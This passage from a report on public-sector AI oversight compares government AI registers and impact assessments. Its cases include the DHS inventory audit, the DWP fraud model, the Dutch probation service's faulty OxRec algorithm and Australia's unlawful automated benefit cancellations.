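| Dutch central government, 2024 | 30 high-risk systems | No risk assessment for more than half of all AI systems |
| California's agencies | No high-risk systems in 2025 | Six a year later, some of them missed in 2025 |
| New York hiring audits, 2025 | One apparent breach among 32 companies | At least 17 |

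A register of AI systems can pass an audit for completeness without telling the people affected how often the systems are wrong. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security's list of AI systems contained the required information. But the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools work, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the current administration's minimal standards.

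Canada has a similar gap between systems and assessments. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden listed 303 uses of automated tools by the federal government, which had by then published fewer than two dozen impact assessments. This suggests that someone looking only at the published assessments would have missed most of the government's use of these tools. The gap does not measure non-compliance, because the list includes pilots, abandoned projects and tools that make no decisions about people.

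### What stopped the faulty systems

There are few documented cases of an impact assessment stopping a system. This is partly because a department that drops a project after an unfavourable assessment has little reason to announce it, while scandals make the news. The published cases therefore understate what assessments achieve, though nobody knows by how much.

Governments sometimes keep using a system after their own assessment finds a problem. In 2024 the British campaign group Public Law Project obtained an internal fairness analysis of a model that the Department for Work and Pensions used to look for fraud in advance payments of Universal Credit. The analysis found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept using the model, which it considered reasonable and proportionate because staff made the final decisions.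 It had not published the analysis, so people affected by the model could not question that reasoning until the campaigners obtained the document.

Inspectors with access to the system have found more. In February 2026 Dutch justice inspectors reported on software that the probation service used in about 44,000 cases a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. Judges used the resulting reports in sentencing and early-release decisions. According to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the system was wrong 20% of the time. In one of its algorithms, OxRec, the formulas for convicted people and suspects had been swapped since 2018. OxRec also did not account properly for drug use, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases it underestimated the risk, so the errors endangered the public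 as well as the people assessed.

A register entry stating OxRec's purpose and data sources could have revealed the Swedish data, but not the swapped formulas, which someone had to find by comparing the code with the published method. Researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 that the algorithm's use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling. The service's director said it had taken the warning seriously but thought there was enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood as relevant. The service stopped using the software only after the inspectors examined it, nearly eight years after the formulas were swapped.

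Outsiders also found most of the other faults. Journalists exposed DUO's student checks and the Swedish parental benefit scores, and court cases ended SyRI and Robodebt. Problems continued in Australia after Robodebt. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but the system kept cancelling them without that review.

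Amsterdam is the clearest exception, because the city stopped Smart Check itself. It did so because of the trial, after outside review and consultation had failed to end the project. Neither Article 27 nor Canada's questionnaire requires a trial on real cases with public results.
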